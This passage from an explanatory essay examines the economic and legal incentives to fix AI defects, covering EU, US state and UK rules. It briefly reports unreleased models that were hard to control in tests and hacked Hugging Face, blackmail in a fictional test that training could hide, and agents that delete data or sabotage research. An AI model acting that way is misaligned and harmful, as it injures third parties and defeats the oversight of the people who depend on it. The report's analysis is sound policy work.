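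Current alignment and control methods may still prove good enough. *Returning to ARC* gives a rough estimate of a 20–30% chance that they will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. But customers can't be expected to pay for protection against that risk if the products they use seem to work.

### Models used only by their developer

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

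OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed that employees have these doubts, although anonymous accounts can't show how many share them.

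The employees' doubts partly support the prediction that poor alignment would prevent companies from deploying their best systems. But that prediction depends on a company gaining little from a model it can't release. An unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and companies can use such models to write software or speed up their own research. Some people also want the companies to sell products based on their strongest models while keeping the models in-house. A developer that can profit from a model without releasing it has less commercial reason to make it safe enough to release.

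A developer that uses its own model has some reason to reduce defects, because it knows more about the model than any customer would and bears the loss if an agent deletes its data or sabotages its research. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that staff observed while testing Claude and using it internally, so the company is at least looking for such failures.

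The developer's own losses still don't include harm to others. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face could be harmed by the models' defects without having bought them, and customers couldn't respond by choosing a safer product because the models weren't for sale.

Employees can apply some of the pressure that customers can't. They see internal test results, and a company that loses its best researchers over safety may fall behind. But Kokotajlo's departure didn't stop OpenAI, and some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

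### Small defects and large ones

Buyers who accept frequent small errors won't necessarily accept a risk of catastrophe. The invented firm gains $2.3 million a year by using an AI that gets 5% of answers wrong. Suppose the firm is worth $50 million and the AI also has a 10% chance each year of bankrupting it. The expected loss is $5 million a year, more than the gain, so the firm should refuse the AI even though it would tolerate 50,000 wrong answers.

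Now suppose the AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm has only $50 million to lose, so its own expected loss is $5,000 a year. A firm that considers only its own finances would refuse a 10% risk of bankruptcy but accept this much more harmful risk to the public.

Real buyers seem more careful when their own stakes are higher. In the Bank of England's survey, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, and in McKinsey's, security was the most common obstacle to scaling AI agents. But these buyers were mostly judging risks they could recognize and would partly bear. Their caution isn't evidence that they would pay to prevent a rare disaster that mainly affected other people.

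Small defects can also be early signs of larger ones. Kutasov and colleagues treat blackmail in a fictional test as a symptom of a broader failure, and they warn that training directly against the test can hide the symptom without fixing that failure. A developer under pressure to satisfy customers quickly may hide a defect in this way, and both the developer and its customers then lose a warning of the larger problem.

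Customers' satisfaction with today's models doesn't show how future models will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues judged that models weren't yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic. Buyers who accept errors from models like these are relying on people to notice failures and limit the damage, which people may not be able to do with a more capable model.

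## What the law requires of deployers and developers, and what it leaves out

Buyers have little financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, to pay for fixes they can't verify, or to guard against disasters that would cost more than they own. Laws address all three problems, but unevenly. Victims of AI errors can claim compensation for injuries more easily than for lost money or unfair treatment. Most European duties on deployers don't begin until December 2027. The main American state laws on catastrophic risk apply only to large developers.

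### Negligence and discrimination claims

A person harmed by someone else's carelessness can often sue for negligence. Judge Learned Hand set out one American test of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

The invented firm from earlier sections could pay reviewers $1 million a year to check its AI's answers, which would spare its customers $2.5 million in losses. A court using Hand's test should therefore find the firm negligent if it didn't hire them. The firm breaks even on the review before counting any lawsuits, so even a few successful claims would give it a reason to hire the reviewers.

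Customers who lose $100 each rarely sue, though. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a well-known exception. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave wrong advice about a discount for bereaved travelers, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger had a stronger claim because he was the airline's customer. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to people who had no dealings with the defendant, which makes it hard for a third party to sue a developer.

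Under American employment discrimination law, a hiring tool that disproportionately screens out one group can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The employer can argue that the tool is job-related and necessary to the business, but still loses if it refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. An employer that turns down a fairer version of its software therefore takes a legal risk, and the software's supplier may share it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could sue a supplier of screening software as an agent of the employers that used it. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

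Federal enforcement has weakened since then. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to claims based on unequal results alone. Rejected applicants can still sue, but each sees only their own result and needs those of many other applicants to show a pattern.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets a victim claim against a developer without proving carelessness. It treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, but an update that substantially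 changes a product can bring it under the new rules.

Developers can't avoid this liability by disclosing a defect, because a warning isn't enough to make an unsafe product safe. They also can't use the liability caps in their contracts against an injured person. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and the manufacturer remains fully liable even if someone else exploited the weakness. That could cover a prompt injection that leads to an injury.

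The directive covers only some kinds of damage, however.

| Damage from a defective AI system | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or medically certified psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a home or personal belongings | Yes |
| Loss of private files that are costly to recover | Yes |
| Loss of a company's files | No |
| Purely financial loss, such as from a wrongly refused loan | No |
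| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | No, though other laws may apply |

Most of the harms described earlier are in the bottom half of the table. The directive gives developers a stronger reason to prevent a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice than to equalize error rates in a hiring tool.

The victim can sue both the developer of a faulty model and the vendor that built it into a product. A deployer counts as a manufacturer only in certain cases, such as when it develops the system itself, presents it under its own name, or changes it substantially and puts it into service. A hospital that only uses a defective product isn't liable under the directive, although a patient might be able to sue it for negligence.

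Victims in some countries may have to wait for these rights, because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania have passed the necessary laws and 12 other countries have prepared drafts.

### The EU AI Act's duties on deployers

Product liability applies only after someone is hurt. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on deployers before any harm occurs when they use AI for purposes the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these purposes include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

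The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of an AI system to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Another duty comes close to regulating deployers that knowingly accept defects. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using the system. But the Act takes its definition of risk from product safety law, which counts only dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A deployer can therefore keep using a system with a known error rate if it can defend that rate, and Article 26 sets no maximum.

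British police aren't subject to the Act. A European force that discovered a similar bias in its face-search software would probably have to tell the regulator without delay, which British police chiefs didn't do. European forces will also have to record each search in a police file, which addresses the gaps in record-keeping that British inspectors found. Some searches will need approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours, but searches that first identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the crime are exempt. That exemption could cover many searches like the British ones.

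Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives healthcare, education and housing as examples of public services. The deployer must identify the groups the system could harm, describe the risks to them, plan what to do if the harm occurs, and send the results to the authorities. This may prompt a deployer to think about unequal errors, but Article 27 doesn't require it to measure them or keep them below any limit.

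None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July.

| High-risk system | When the duties start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, credit or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
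| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems could discourage repairs. A private employer that installs a biased hiring tool in November 2027 can keep using it without taking on these duties until the tool's design changes significantly. Correcting the bias might require such a change.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook*. Article 27 isn't on the Act's list of breaches that carry this fine, so penalties for skipping the rights assessment depend mainly on national law. Each country also decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

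Punzi and colleagues point out that even a willing deployer may struggle to oversee a system if its vendor can't get technical details from the model's developer.

The July amendments are much stricter about one defect. Since 2 December 2026, suppliers have been barred from selling an AI system in the EU if it lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The safeguards must also address reported misuse, so a supplier can't knowingly leave this defect unfixed. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system to make such material, and can still use a poorly protected system for lawful purposes.

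### Colorado replaces a duty of care with notices

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law, which never took effect, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments.

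Colorado's replacement AI law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it. Deployers must notify people before such a decision and explain an unfavorable one within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). Developers and deployers must also keep records. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $20,000.

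Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticizes the law for exempting many industries and not giving individuals the right to sue. People can correct inaccurate personal information, but they can get a human to reconsider a decision only in some cases.

These rights should help a person whose loan application failed because the system used the wrong income. They do less about unequal error rates, which nobody can detect from a single explanation. The 2024 law would have required deployers to show reasonable care, giving them a reason to check for unequal error rates. Without that duty, whether they check depends on older discrimination law and their own initiative.

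### State laws on rare, severe harm

California, New York and Illinois have laws about severe harm from the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

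New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks.

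Unlike market pressure, these laws don't rely on a customer noticing a defect. California's law also covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Outside audits could show whether a developer does what it has promised.

But the state laws leave developers to decide much of what counts as acceptable risk. The fines are also small. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

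The three state laws don't bind deployers. A company that gave an AI agent control of dangerous equipment against the developer's advice wouldn't break any of them, though it might break other safety laws. They also don't require a deployer to consider the risk of a disaster that would cost more than the deployer owns.

### Britain's plan for police facial recognition

British police forces have to consider equality when they adopt new technology. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a force had broken this duty because it hadn't tried to satisfy itself that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court didn't have to find that the software was biased.

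The Home Office announced in November 2026 that it would make the rules more specific. Technology that police use would need rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Forces would have to follow a legal code of practice, and a new watchdog would monitor them and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework would also cover other public bodies that use such tools. The plan still needs legislation, and the announcement gives no start date.

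A testing requirement alone wouldn't have stopped police chiefs from restoring the more biased setting in 2024, because they already had an independent laboratory's findings. The watchdog could make more difference if it receives test results promptly and can challenge the match threshold as well as the choice of software.

The Home Office also wants a law limiting facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. That rule would limit the use of street cameras but not searches of stored photographs, where testers found the most serious bias. Because the plan concerns biometrics and similar technologies, it doesn't appear to cover the Home Office's own AI summaries of asylum interviews.

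### How knowing about a defect affects liability

Knowing about a defect can weaken a deployer's legal position. It makes harm easier to foresee, which helps a victim prove negligence, and in the United States it can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger, and the court objected that the company had weighed human lives against the cost of a fix. A deployer that wrote down the decision rule S > E × L + M, and counted only its own losses in L, could give a jury similar evidence.

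This can discourage testing. Suppose a firm expects to pay $0.5 million in damages if it never tests its AI, and $1.5 million if it tests, finds a defect and changes nothing. If the firm will deploy the AI whatever the result, a $1,800 test that finds a defect also adds $1 million to its expected damages.

Ignorance isn't a reliable defense, however. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected AI behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document how they control risks. A record showing that a deployer found a defect and reduced it is much better evidence for the deployer than one showing that it ignored the defect it found.

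Courts and legislators can remove the advantage of not testing by holding companies responsible for what a reasonable test would have shown. In the example, the firm would then face $1.5 million in damages with or without the test, so it would have no legal reason to avoid testing. The Bridges ruling has a similar effect on British public bodies. Under the European Union's product liability directive, a developer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, judged by the most advanced knowledge available rather than the developer's own. If a developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence in court, the judge must presume that the product is defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

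Legislators can also require tests directly, but New York City's experience shows this is not enough. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders can't easily tell because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

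Safe harbors legally protect companies that test their systems. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself by showing that it found a violation through its own testing and followed a recognized risk-management framework. Colorado's 2024 law contained a similar defense for companies that also corrected the problem. American credit law lets lenders keep some voluntary tests for discrimination confidential if they correct the likely violations they find. But it doesn't protect an analysis of existing loan files, which is probably the cheapest way to test a lending model.

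A safe harbor should protect a company only if it repairs the serious defects its tests find or stops using the system. If testing alone were enough, a deployer could measure a serious defect, leave it in place and still avoid liability. Protecting companies on this condition encourages them to test without rewarding those that knowingly leave defects in place.

Privacy law can be another obstacle, because a deployer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity. The European Union's July amendments let deployers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

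### The case against more rules

Much of the cost of complying with a law doesn't depend on how often a deployer uses AI. If a new law cost every deployer $150,000 a year, the invented firm, which gains $2.3 million a year from its AI, would still deploy it. A firm with 50,000 queries a year would gain only $115,000 and would have to give up the AI, even if its error rate were acceptable.

Such complaints have influenced legislators. The EU attributed its postponement partly to heavier compliance burdens than expected, since the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. In Colorado, technology companies warned that the 2024 law would lead businesses to avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to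 replace 2024 law* (2026). European business leaders have similarly warned that inconsistent national laws on product liability could increase litigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

Legislators can reduce these costs by exempting small deployers or giving them simpler duties. But a faulty hiring tool harms a rejected applicant just as much when the company using it is small. It may be better to require only cheap precautions from small deployers, such as telling people when AI affects a decision.

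Rules can also delay systems that make fewer mistakes than staff. In the earlier example, the invented firm's AI makes half as many errors as its staff, so each year of delay would leave both the firm and its customers worse off. Regulators can limit this loss by comparing the AI with the process it replaces, rather than counting only the AI's errors, and by allowing a controlled trial while they gather evidence. Badly designed rules could also reduce safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak minimum standard for deployers lets the developer do less.

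Another objection is that existing law already covers much of the harm. Employers can't discriminate through software any more than through an interviewer, and negligence law applies whatever technology a company uses. Updating old rules for AI would also avoid creating two sets of duties for the same conduct. This argument is strongest where victims know what happened and can afford to sue. It is weaker for a claimant who never learns that AI summarized an interview, or for a suspect whose name came from an unrecorded search. Colorado's notices and the European logging duties give victims evidence they can use in claims under older laws.

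The Trump administration opposes much of this regulation. President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). EPIC calls Colorado's law a prime target of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) links the narrower law to scrutiny by both the federal government and the state's own governor. A federal magistrate judge had suspended enforcement of the 2024 law while xAI challenged it, according to LawFuel.

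Supporters of a single national standard reasonably argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different AI rules in every state, particularly developers that sell the same model everywhere. But blocking state laws without passing a federal one would leave many defects not covered by any specific rule. Colorado's House passed the replacement law 57–6 and its Senate passed it 34–1, which suggests that modest rules can attract support from both parties.

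A December 2025 executive order objected to Colorado's 2024 law for a different reason, warning that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results in order to treat groups equally. This conflict can arise when, for instance, a prediction is equally accurate for two groups but leads to different selection rates. But correcting unequal errors doesn't always create such a conflict. Raising the match threshold in police face searches, for example, reduces bias by removing false matches.

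These objections are stronger against broad duties with uncertain costs than against requirements to measure common errors and tell affected people about AI decisions. Some defects cost far more to test for than others, so a sensible rule would require expensive testing only where the possible harm is great.

### Defects that fall between the rules

The AI and product liability rules described above largely do not cover many of the defects below, though a victim may still have a claim for them under contract, negligence or discrimination law.

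| Defect | Who may be harmed | What the rules miss |
|---|---|---|
| False statements by an ordinary customer service chatbot | Customers who lose money | Europe's product liability directive excludes purely financial losses, and ordinary customer service isn't a high-risk use |
| Faulty summaries that British officials read before deciding a case | Asylum claimants | The planned police rules don't cover them, and British limits on automated decisions don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved |
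| Unequal errors that a deployer hasn't measured | Applicants, patients and borrowers | Colorado dropped its duty of care, and Europe's rights assessment doesn't require error rates by group |
| Agents that delete a company's files | The company and its customers | The product liability directive excludes data used for work |
| Excessive agreement that leads to bad decisions | Users and people close to them | The directive compensates injuries and damage to property or private data, but not bad decisions that only cost money |
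| Dangerous use of a powerful model by an American deployer | The public | The three state laws on severe harm bind only developers |
| Defects in high-risk systems that private European firms already use | Workers, applicants and customers | The AI Act's duties on deployers start only after a significant design change |
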